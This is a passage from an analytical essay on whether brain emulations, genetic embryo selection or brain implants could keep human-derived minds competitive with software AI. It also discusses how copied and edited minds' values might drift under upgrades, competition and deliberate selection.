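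Even if AI analysed the images for free, twenty of today's best electron microscopes would take about four years to photograph one mouse brain. Other methods might avoid this delay. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine detail, and barcoding gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can match its fragments across a gap. Neither has worked on a whole mammalian brain at the necessary resolution.

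Faster research would also not put emulations ahead by itself. An AI that could solve the remaining problems of neuroscience could presumably do other skilled work too, such as drafting contracts. It might bring the first human emulation forward from 2100 to 2045, but the emulation would still arrive after the AI that made it possible. Those 55 years could determine whether someone lives long enough to be uploaded, but they might not affect whether uploads hold power.

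PATHFINDER is a narrow system that traces neurons and cannot do a lawyer's job. If such systems were enough to build emulations, a society could use them while holding back AI that competes with people.

### Proposals to put emulation first

A government that wanted emulations to come first could restrict general AI development and fund brain research. It might want this because an emulated person would start with human concerns and affections, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a software AI. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a related hope that AI with an architecture like the brain's might be easier to align with human values.

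The restriction would have to last a long time. At the historical pace, mapping a human brain is more than eighty years away. Even if research went ten times as fast, a pause would have to last more than eight years for the map alone, and longer if structure turned out to be a poor guide to function. AI companies would lose a great deal of money, and any country that broke the agreement could take the lead. Limiting large computing clusters, one obvious way to enforce a pause, would also hinder emulation, because a model of a human brain needs the same kind of hardware.

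Even if emulation arrived first, software AI would still be a danger, and who controlled the first emulations would matter as much as the order of arrival. The emulations could become AI researchers, and a thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would do a million person-years of work in a year. If they spent that time making AI safe, the delay to software AI might have been well worth it. But if a company owned them and told them to build a more powerful AI, the world could reach the same danger with far less time to react.

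The case for developing brain emulation before software AI is stronger if people would otherwise build AI they could not control. Even an expensive, risky delay might then be preferable. But in the early years of a pause, when emulation was still far off, the benefit would come from the pause itself, which people could use to study AI safety without emulating anyone.

### Whether emulations could be improved after copying

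After the scan, an emulation's operator could speed it up and give it more working memory. The operator could also record every neuron at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. To learn what a circuit does, the operator could save the emulation's state, change the circuit in one copy, and compare it with an unchanged copy. Researchers might therefore learn more about the brain from a year with the first emulation than from decades of animal experiments.

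This weakens the claim that copied brains are hard to redesign, because ignorance of how they work would not last. But they might still not catch up, because AI developers would be improving their systems at the same time, with a head start and without having to preserve anyone's personality. If emulations are conscious, the experiments would also be done on a person. A failed change might leave one of the lawyer's copies terrified or unable to recognise her husband, whereas with a software AI it may waste a week of computing.

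The improvements might eventually leave little of the original design. An emulation that replaced its language areas, memory and planning with software parts could perhaps match the best AI, but largely because it had itself become a software AI.

### Observations that would favour each side

The zebrafish may provide the first good test of brain emulation. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, and they plan to release a map of the same animal's brain. If a model built from the map alone could predict the recording, laboratories would have much more reason to think they could emulate a brain whose activity they had never measured. The case for emulation would also be stronger if a worm model correctly predicted the effects of silencing neurons in experiments its builders had not seen, or if the cost of mapping mouse tissue fell steeply.

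Repeated failure to emulate the worm, even with complete recordings and maps of its chemical signals, would favour software AI. So would evidence that a faithful model has to track individual molecules at each synapse, since the scan would then have to capture far more detail and the computer would have to simulate it. A long plateau in AI's ability to do real jobs would help emulation's chances more than another rise in test scores would hurt them, because the plateau would give neuroscientists the decades they may need.

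Zanichelli and colleagues expect a working mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in a human one. If AI can already do most paid work by then, investors will need a reason other than labour to fund human emulation, such as dying customers who want to go on living.

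## Whether genetic enhancement and brain implants could keep people competitive

People might also keep up with software AI without leaving their bodies. Parents could use genetic enhancement to have much cleverer children, or adults could use implants to connect their brains to AI. Unlike an emulation, an enhanced person would meet the test of having a human body.

Supporters have some reason for optimism. Evolution shaped the brain to keep people alive and fertile on limited food, so the smartest person so far is probably not the smartest possible. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

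### What choosing among embryos can add

The clinic in the earlier example reads each embryo's genome and calculates a polygenic score. The score adds up thousands of genetic variants, giving each one a weight according to how strongly it goes with the trait in large studies. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, their expected gain over a random choice is

expected gain = E(n) × s

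Here n is the number of embryos, and s is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the predicted scores among siblings. E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average. For ten embryos, it is 1.54.

The best-known estimate comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, so the best of ten would be expected to score 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, above the average. The post compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

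That spread of 7.5 points requires a very good predictor, one that explains half of all the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people. If a predictor explains a share r² of the variation in IQ, the spread among siblings is therefore 15 × √(r²/2), which equals 7.5 when r² is 0.5.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, using a real score that explained only 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability. They simulated the children of 500 randomly matched couples from the genomes of young Greek men. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing the highest-scoring of five gained about 2.5.

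*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports a much stronger score, from a commercial product that its authors' company maintains. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, a difference of one standard deviation between siblings' scores predicted a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a 13-question reasoning test. Such a short test is a noisy measure of ability. Correcting for the noise and adding a sample of American children raised the estimate to 0.448.

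The table applies the formula to each of these predictors. It also includes a ceiling from the online essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which takes 14% as the most that scores built from standard genetic studies could explain within families.

| Predictor | Spread among siblings (IQ points) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
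| Idealised assumption of 2014 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Academic score of 2019 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Essay's ceiling | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Company score of 2026, uncorrected | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Company score of 2026, corrected for test noise | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The company's uncorrected result is just below the essay's ceiling, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the correction. The correction is reasonable, because parents presumably care more about their child's ability than her score on a short test. A reader commenting at the online magazine Aporia reports a similar figure, about 7 points from ten embryos, from the online calculator of Herasight, an embryo-testing company.

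Outsiders cannot fully check the 2026 score, however, because the authors withheld the method for building it. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The editors published it but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much variation the score predicts. The authors did repeat their analysis with a score built from public data. Their own score also works less well for some groups. In the American sample, it kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the sample included only 136 East Asian Americans.

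### Why parents would gain less than the table suggests

A typical cycle of in vitro fertilisation yields about five viable embryos, and the best one may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern, modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients. A genetic score that could in theory gain 3 IQ points from ten embryos gained only 0.39 points in the model for one group and 0.68 for the other. If the same proportion were still lost, the company's 7.3-point gain would shrink to between one and two points.

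Each additional embryo would help less than the one before. With the company's score, the couple with twenty embryos would gain 8.9 points, only 1.6 more than a couple with ten, and a couple with a hundred would gain about 12.

The average gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues examined real families with an average of ten children and found that the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. By their formula, a child chosen with the company's score would have a 95% chance of having an IQ within about 26 points of the prediction. Parents could easily spend thousands of dollars on selection and have a child less clever than her unselected brother.

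Choosing for intelligence might also have unwanted effects. The online essay describes a study in which genetic variants linked to higher cognitive ability in children who carried them tended to be linked to lower ability in children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. According to the essay, this is probably due to confounding, but if the pattern were real, some of the gain might disappear in the next generation. The 2026 paper is more reassuring about the children themselves, linking higher scores with fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis and finding no rise in autistic traits.

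*PEStimate*, a paper on predicting disease risk, reports that several professional societies have criticised polygenic screening of embryos for disease as not clinically useful. Their reasons, that the predictions are weak and there are few embryos to choose from, apply equally to screening for intelligence.

A small average gain could still matter if many people shared it. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child in a generation gained 7.3 points, that would rise to about 1 in 170, more than four times as many. If only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 3%. Average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so gains of this size have happened before without any selection.

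### Repeated selection and gene editing

Breeders get much larger changes by selecting over many generations. Shulman and Bostrom considered how a laboratory might do the same with human embryos in a few years, without waiting for any of them to grow up. The procedure, iterated embryo selection, has four steps:

1. Read the genomes of a group of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
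3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

If each round raised IQ by 7.3 points, five rounds would raise it by about 36. If the children varied as much as other people do, more than a quarter of them would have an IQ above 145. At six months a round, the laboratory could finish in two and a half years.

This calculation is optimistic because selection uses up the variation it depends on, and because researchers built the scores by studying ordinary people. A variant that adds half a point in an ordinary genome may do nothing, or cause harm, in one that already has thousands of favourable variants. The first children would in effect be an experiment whose result nobody would know for years.

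The main technical obstacle is turning stem cells into working human eggs and sperm. Scientists have come closer in rodents than in people. *Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference article, cites a median forecast on Metaculus that the first baby from such cells will be born by 2033. Iterated selection would need the same technique to work reliably for several generations. Gwern guessed that producing the first optimised embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million.

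The resulting children would also be less closely related to the people who raised them. To avoid inbreeding, a laboratory might start with many donors, so a couple might contribute little or none of their child's DNA. A woman would still give birth to the child, so the child would pass the human-body test. But a father who wants his own descendants to share in the future might see little difference between raising such a child and adopting. Opinion surveys have found between 13% and 28% approval for testing embryos for intelligence, although support for in vitro fertilisation rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978.

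Gene editing would keep the child fully related to her parents. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He targeted one gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands. If an average edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a clinic would need a hundred accurate edits to add ten points. It would also have to know which variants cause the difference, because a polygenic score can rely on variants that only tend to lie near the causal ones. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly as saying that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

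### How long a child takes to grow up

A girl whose parents chose her embryo in 2026 would turn 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in her late twenties, around 2054. In under three years, the tasks that AI models could complete in METR's tests went from ones that take skilled people minutes to ones that take them hours. Even if AI progress slowed sharply, she would enter a very different labour market from the one her parents had prepared her for.

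Repeated selection improves the embryo, but the child still takes just as long to grow up. Ordinary selection over several generations is even slower, because at 7.3 points every 25 years, a family would take more than a century to gain 36 points. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years.

Intelligence would not remove her other disadvantages either. Even if she became the best contract lawyer in history, she would still need sleep, and there would be only one of her. A cheap enough AI would undercut her, as it would undercut Hanson's emulated lawyers. She might keep the few cases in which a small difference in quality was worth a lot of money.

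Interventions in adults would avoid the wait, but the known ones are weak. Better nutrition helps malnourished people. One commenter on *SRG 4* put the gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 points. Correcting it is probably a bargain for a poor country, but it only brings people up to normal human ability.

### What brain implants can do now

An implant can read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or do both. Reading is more advanced for controlling computers. Electrodes record neural activity in a region that plans movement, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements. A paralysed person can then move a cursor by trying to move their hand.

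Neuralink makes a brain implant with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. The first person received one in January 2024, and the company reported twelve recipients by September 2025. Its first patient controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. In a Stanford trial published in 2023, an implant turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. It got about a quarter of the words wrong when using a large vocabulary.

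These results can transform the life of someone who cannot speak or move. The engineer with the implant would gain very little from them, since she can already talk and type. At 8 bits a second, she would take more than eleven days to send her colleague a one-megabyte drawing by thought.

Writing information into the brain is cruder than reading from it, and no implant can give someone a memory of a book she has not read. Cochlear implants stimulate the nerve that carries sound, and deep brain stimulation relieves symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In both cases, the signal becomes useful mostly through the brain's own processing.

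Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026, aims to go much further. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence, and says its devices should exchange information with the brain at much higher bandwidth than existing ones. The co-founders include several scientists who work on brain interfaces and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the company plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026) adds that it is developing ultrasound technology to avoid invasive surgery.

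Investors put about $250 million into the company's first funding round, which valued it at about $850 million, according to press estimates cited by TechInformed. OpenAI did not disclose the terms. The company still has to show that molecules and ultrasound can carry more information than electrodes do, and that they are safe in a healthy person's brain.

### What merging with AI would require

A faster connection would help only if communication speed were what held people back, which Bostrom doubts. His reasons, given in *SRG 4*, are that implants carry substantial health risks, our senses are hard to improve on as a way of getting information into the brain, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second. A student who struggles with quantum mechanics can see the words on the page but has trouble understanding them.

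An implant also couldn't simply copy knowledge into someone's head. Each brain represents ideas in its own way, so a pattern that means "bridge" in one woman's brain might mean nothing in her sister's. An implant would have to learn a different code for each person, and perhaps keep relearning it as that person's brain changed.

Suppose engineers solve all this, and the woman with the implant asks an AI to design a bridge. The AI sends a complete design into her memory within a second. To check whether the bridge will stand, she still has to think it through at the speed of her own neurons. She could let the AI check the design too, but then it would be doing all the engineering, while she experienced the answer as her own idea. To contribute more, she would need faster or larger reasoning circuits, which would mean replacing or extending much of her brain.

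Scott Alexander makes a similar objection in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He argues that having a calculator in your head is not much better than holding one, and that a real merger would require rewiring every part of your brain until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still yours. He adds that people have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm if anyone wanted that.

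People already put some tools inside their bodies, such as pacemakers and artificial hips. These replace failing parts and do jobs that change little from decade to decade, whereas AI software changes within months. A lawyer with a laptop can switch to a better model in an afternoon, but if she had a particular system wired through the memory and language areas of her brain, she might need another operation to replace it. An implant that connected her to external software would avoid this problem, but the thinking would still happen outside her brain.

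If the engineer instead replaced her brain with AI components bit by bit, the final system might be as capable as any AI. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement could say that she had survived, but the AI components might make nearly all of the decisions.

### The example of chess teams

Alexander also argues that a human part would soon make an AI worse. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he says, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for human–AI mergers to be over before the technology for merging exists.

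The history broadly supports him, although the dates fit less neatly. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and machines. They beat teams that included grandmasters, apparently because they were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. At a freestyle event in 2014, teams won 53 games and programs on their own won 42. These totals are not adjusted for how many of each took part, but they suggest that people could still contribute 17 years after Deep Blue's victory.

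Chess programs have become far stronger since then. In top-level correspondence chess, players may consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all games now end in draws. We would expect this if the humans added nothing, but also if both sides played almost perfectly, so the draws don't rule out a small human contribution.

People may also stay useful for longer in other fields than in chess. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can find its mistakes by playing itself millions of times. A hospital manager has to decide which patients matter most when money is short, and practice games can't settle that. But the amateurs of 2005 succeeded because the programs made errors that people could recognise. In any job, a human partner improves the result only while she can tell when the AI is wrong.

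The chess teams were also partnerships between people and computers, and they required no surgery. If people and AI work best together for a while, they can do so with screens and keyboards. That period may matter a great deal for wages and safety, but it gives people little reason to get an implant.

### Halting AI to raise human intelligence

If enhanced people could not keep pace with AI, governments could stop AI development to let them catch up. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He has also argued that humanity should use such a halt to make people more intelligent.

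Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI has to be safe the first time. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one, so researchers would need to tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound before trying it. He thinks today's researchers are not good enough at this, but that much cleverer ones might be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, took an early interest in the idea. Shulman was a research fellow there when he worked on his paper with Bostrom, and MIRI's *New Paper* described iterated embryo selection as strategically relevant to building friendly AI.

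The length of the halt depends on the method of enhancement. If laboratories could begin iterated selection in 2033, the date Metaculus forecasters gave for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells, the first children would be born around 2037, after five rounds and a pregnancy. They might start research at 25, in 2062. If they needed ten years to solve the problem, the halt would have to last until 2072, or about 45 years. A safe way to enhance adults, which nobody has, could shorten this to perhaps a decade or two.

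During those decades, governments would have to track advanced chips, inspect large data centres and deal with any country that refused to take part. This would get harder if researchers found ways to train powerful systems on fewer chips. A ban on enormous computing clusters would hardly slow genetic enhancement, though, because fertility clinics and genetics laboratories do not need them. It would be more likely to slow brain emulation.

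One objection is that AI safety researchers may need experiments on powerful systems more than they need greater intelligence. If so, a ban on building those systems would take away what they need to study. Yudkowsky would answer that experiments on weak systems may mislead people about strong ones. The disagreement is hard to resolve because it concerns how systems that do not exist yet would behave.

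Cleverer people could also build dangerous AI sooner. When a commenter on *SRG 4* proposed enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk, another replied that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. Exceptionally able physicists, for example, designed the first nuclear weapons. Enhancement helps only if it improves judgement at least as much as technical skill, or if the halt remains in force while the enhanced generation decides what to do. Some of the enhanced children would presumably prefer music or medicine to AI safety, and their parents would have no right to stop them.

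Even if everything went well, the plan would not keep people competitive forever. Once the enhanced researchers knew how to build a superhuman AI safely, somebody would probably build one, and it could outperform the researchers as easily as it outperformed everyone else. People would have to rely on the AI's goals to protect their interests, though the halt would have given them a better chance of getting those goals right.

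## Whether copied and edited minds would keep human values

Minds derived from humans might keep their power only by changing so much that they no longer cared about what people care about now. An emulation that replaced its memory and planning with better parts, then made a million copies of itself, would still have begun as a human being, but it might no longer love anyone, enjoy a joke or mind the suffering of strangers.

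A copied or edited mind's values could change in three ways. Upgrades might accidentally damage them, competition might favour copies that cared about fewer things, or someone might deliberately select copies for loyalty or hard work. Accidents and competition both cause value drift, the gradual change in what a mind or lineage cares about without anyone choosing the end result.

### Accidental change

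Suppose that a laboratory upgrades the emulated lawyer from Hanson's scenario, and that each upgrade has a 99% chance of leaving her sympathy for strangers intact. If the upgrades are independent and lost sympathy never returns, then after n upgrades

chance that she still has it = 0.99ⁿ

The chance that the lawyer keeps her sympathy is about 50% after 69 upgrades, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. The laboratory might never find a reason to stop, since each upgrade looks safe on its own. Sympathy is also only one of the traits that make her recognisable. If she has ten such traits, each with the same independent risk, she will keep between three and four of them on average after 100 upgrades, and the chance that she keeps all ten is about 1 in 23,000.

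These figures assume that lost sympathy is never restored. If the laboratory tests her after every upgrade, catches nine in ten losses and reverses them from a backup, the risk per upgrade falls to 0.1%, and she has a 90% chance of keeping her sympathy through all 100. The figures also assume that the upgrades are independent, which may be wrong. An engineer who misunderstands a circuit involved in affection may damage it every time, while one who understands it may never do so. Sympathy can also fade gradually, with each loss too small for a test to detect, but the formula treats it as either present or gone.

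The formula also describes a single mind. If a thousand copies of the lawyer went through separate series of upgrades, about 370 of them would still feel sympathy at the end. Sympathy would be rarer, but it would die out only if the copies who had lost it made more copies of themselves than the rest did.

A mind can also change without any upgrade, because its old desires may lead it to want different things in new surroundings. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases an argument for this by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Someone who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans could hardly have predicted that they would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want outside its training. The argument is weaker for Ruth's emulation, who would start with Ruth's actual tastes,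 but nothing in Ruth's life shows what she would do if she could switch off grief.

### Competition among copies

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom disputes the belief that evolution tends to produce better and better forms of life. He describes two futures in which evolution still produces complex, intelligent organisation but removes everything that makes life worth living.

In one scenario, uploads hire programs to do parts of their thinking. An upload might begin by renting an arithmetic module for her accounts, then hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life. Each step makes sense because the module does the job better or more cheaply than she can. But if the modules feel nothing and she eventually outsources everything, her affairs will continue with no one experiencing them. *Technology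 will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists an "inability to become mindless outsourcers" among people's present limitations.

In Bostrom's other future, minds may remain conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy music, sport, friendship and jokes because enjoying them, or something closely connected with them, helped our ancestors survive and have children. The same tastes may not be profitable in a later economy. At the low wages in Hanson's scenario, an uploaded lawyer who spent an hour painting would still have to pay for that hour's electricity.

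Even a small advantage could spread quickly. Suppose one copy in a million has no wish to paint or rest, so her lineage grows 5% more than the others in each round of copying. Her lineage would make up half the population after about 283 rounds, even if no one disliked or forbade painting. At one round a week, that would take less than five and a half years.

Play and art might survive if they served as signals of ability or health. A man's wit shows that he has a quick mind, and a peacock's enormous tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that this would protect human pleasures for long, because minds that can prove their abilities with less effort don't need elaborate displays. An employer could test a copy of the lawyer directly and would learn nothing more from her paintings.

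The workers might be happy, however. *Superintelligence 18*, another instalment of the reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, gives reasons for uncertainty about this. Employers would probably choose people who like work, and emulations would escape injury, but it is unclear whether happiness helps anyone work harder. If it does, competition could fill the world with happy workers. That might satisfy someone who judges successors only by their well-being, but it would not satisfy someone who also wants them to have friends and hobbies.

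Hanson expects selection to produce more than a taste for work. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. People today want food, sex, status and children for separate reasons, and these desires can fail to produce descendants in new conditions, as the desire for sex does when people use contraception. A mind that directly wanted more descendants could work out the best way to have them in any conditions.

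### Whether competition has to strip values away

Millidge (2025) argues in a talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that competition can't always destroy what humans value, because humans are themselves a product of fierce competition. Groups whose members help one another beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. It also favoured curiosity, because animals have to explore, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. Competition doesn't make everything the same, either. Plankton compete for sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean, yet there are many kinds of them. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks.

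Millidge adds that this sort of cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power, gains to share, repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated, and limited computing power. The last condition matters because "do not steal" is a useful rule for people who cannot calculate every consequence of a theft, but a mind that could identify the few safe thefts would not need it.

Emulations might meet these conditions among themselves. Two clans of similar strength that traded every day would have good reason to stay honest and perhaps even friendly. A clan running at a thousand times human speed would have much less reason to stay kind to biological people, who could neither punish it nor offer it much. Competition could therefore weaken its concern for them even while keeping similar clans friendly with each other.

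Values may also drift when competition is mild. Millidge argues that spare resources mostly lead to random change, because there are more ways to move away from a good arrangement than to improve it. Hanson similarly suggests in *the past and future of good and evil* that weak selection over the last few centuries has let rich societies drift back towards the attitudes of foragers. If he is right, some modern values spread because competition had weakened, including values that people hope to protect from competition. That doesn't make these values bad, but it suggests that the values of a rich and peaceful society of uploads would drift too.

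Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* offers another way out by separating the worker from the values that direct the work. A mother can hire a security guard to protect her children even if she isn't strong and the guard doesn't love them. Similarly, an upload might let software AIs compete for her while she kept her slow mind, her husband and her paintings. She would need AIs that reliably served her, but she would not have to edit herself to match them.

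Her values would then survive if her AIs could do whatever her rivals' AIs did. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For example, someone who wants happy lives and someone who wants paperclips can gather energy and build factories in the same way. They differ only in how they finally use the resources.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail. The upload might refuse to lie or exploit others even if her rival is willing to. She also has a frail family to protect, and she spends resources on checks against value drift that a less careful rival skips. His hardest case is a rival that values growth itself, which he compares to a locust. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. Even the paperclip maker would not do this, because it needs some resources left to make into paperclips.

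The danger from such rivals depends partly on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk gives defenders perhaps an 80% chance of having it, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20%. No one has evidence that could establish such a number. Carlsmith also allows that locusts might be conscious. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, and if any intelligent mind that reflects on itself is conscious, a world of locusts would contain a great deal of experience. He is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure, beauty and kindness to the weak.

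### Copies selected for self-sacrifice

Values could also change because somebody decided what a population of copies should want. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In the abstract of a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects.

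Employers could copy and delete uploaded workers to raise productivity. A lawyer works best when she is rested and interested, perhaps for one hour in a good day. Her employer could save her in that state, run a copy for each short job, and delete each copy before she tired. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on any task that takes under an hour. But it requires deleting vast numbers of copies, and a copy who cared mainly about her own life would try to escape.

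The employer therefore looks for copies who won't:

1. Make thousands of copies and train or alter each one differently.
2. Test their loyalty in staged situations, and inspect their software directly.
3. Keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.
4. Run fresh copies of the template for short periods, replacing each one before experience can change her values.

The last step prevents drift because every copy starts from the same saved state. The values then stop changing once someone has chosen them, so the risk is that the choice was bad.

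Some people might need little alteration to accept deletion. Someone who accepts Parfit's view that identity is not what matters might see deletion as similar to forgetting one drunken evening, if a copy from the night before lives on. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies would take up her projects. Shulman also points out that even a selfish upload would want unselfish copies. If she makes two and cares equally about both, she will want them to care about each other.

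Once wages are near subsistence, a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. The same willingness to die would make them dangerous in war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90% of its inhabitants in return. Such losses would horrify ordinary people but hardly deter a superorganism, which could replace the dead from saved copies on new hardware.

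Hanson doubts this in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that animals and human organisations share values closely on small scales, such as a single brain or a firm, and much less on large ones. Keeping values aligned takes a lot of resources when parts of a system have to adapt to different circumstances. If a thousand copies of the lawyer learn a thousand specialties, it may be impossible to merge what they learned into one template, and a clan that keeps returning to the template will innovate less. Human minds have also evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further towards loyalty might make them less mentally agile.

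Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before she is created that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. He accepts that identical workers would find it easier to agree on values, but sees no reason for that agreement to spread to a whole civilisation.

Hanson's reply is persuasive about size but less reassuring about character, because his own scenario includes the plumber who keeps only one of each day's thousand copies. A market that ran on contracts would still favour people who accept deletion calmly, though Hanson expects weaker selection than a superorganism would need. Each of those people might remember a childhood and grieve for a dead parent, so they would not seem alien individually, but a whole population that didn't mind being deleted at the end of the workday would be much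 stranger.

### Change between human generations

Human values have drifted with every generation. The essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* suggests that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion, sexual freedom and equality between men and women. Forethought, a research organisation, argues similarly in a defence of handing the future to AIs that values will shift dramatically over long periods in any case, so the prospect of alien values is not an objection to that plan in particular.

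Past change may still be a poor guide. According to Lantz, one reply to Hanson is that people's core values have changed little. A medieval peasant and a modern surgeon disagree about God and marriage, but both were born with the capacity to feel pain, become attached to their parents and resent people who cheat. These inborn capacities have always limited how far culture could change people's values, but an engineer who edits an emulation can remove them.

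The speed of change matters too. Hanson observed in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* that values have changed faster when people's abilities changed faster, so people now live through more of the change. Old people already dislike some of what the young believe. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, a biological human could see forty generations' worth of new opinions in a year, too fast to argue with any of them.

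The comparison with history does succeed against anyone who wants no change at all, since an earlier ban on change would have preserved slavery. Forethought suggests a compromise in which current values govern nearby space and distant regions go to whatever produces the most value. This would protect people who like their present way of life, but they would have to trust those in distant regions to keep the agreement.

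### Minds that can inspect themselves

An emulation could protect her values in ways no human has been able to. Ruth's emulation, for example, could wake a copy saved ten years earlier and ask what it thought of her. She could also try an upgrade on a copy before accepting it herself. If she wants her daughter to be happy, she would have a reason to refuse an upgrade that would stop her from wanting that.

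These checks could change how the risk of drift adds up. If each upgrade carries the same risk to a trait, whether 1% or any other level above zero, the trait will almost certainly disappear eventually. But suppose Ruth gets better at checking, so that the risk is 1% for the first upgrade and halves with each upgrade after that. The total risk then stays below 2%, however many upgrades she has. So a mind could, in principle, go on changing forever without losing what it cares about.

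The checks have weaknesses. If Ruth has slowly become less sympathetic, she may dismiss her younger copy's alarm as sentimental. She also has to decide which changes count as damage, because a person who learns to forgive her brother has changed her values and may be glad of it. Checks take time and money, so where competition is fierce, Ruth may lose business to an emulation that skips them. The essay on goal preservation leaves open whether an advanced civilisation would ever manage to make its goals permanent, and adds that much may change before it does.

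The checks would protect bad values as well as good ones. A warlord who had himself scanned could use the same backups to make sure he never became less ruthless.

Choosing the values of minds that do not exist yet is a different problem. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to a different button, which instead creates Bill, who follows moral rules. That person has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. This is a fair defence of choosing which copies to make, but it does not apply to editing an emulation who is already running and likes herself as she is.

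### Coordination and its dangers

Careful individuals cannot stop selection if less careful ones multiply faster. Bostrom therefore argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind prosper. This would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced.

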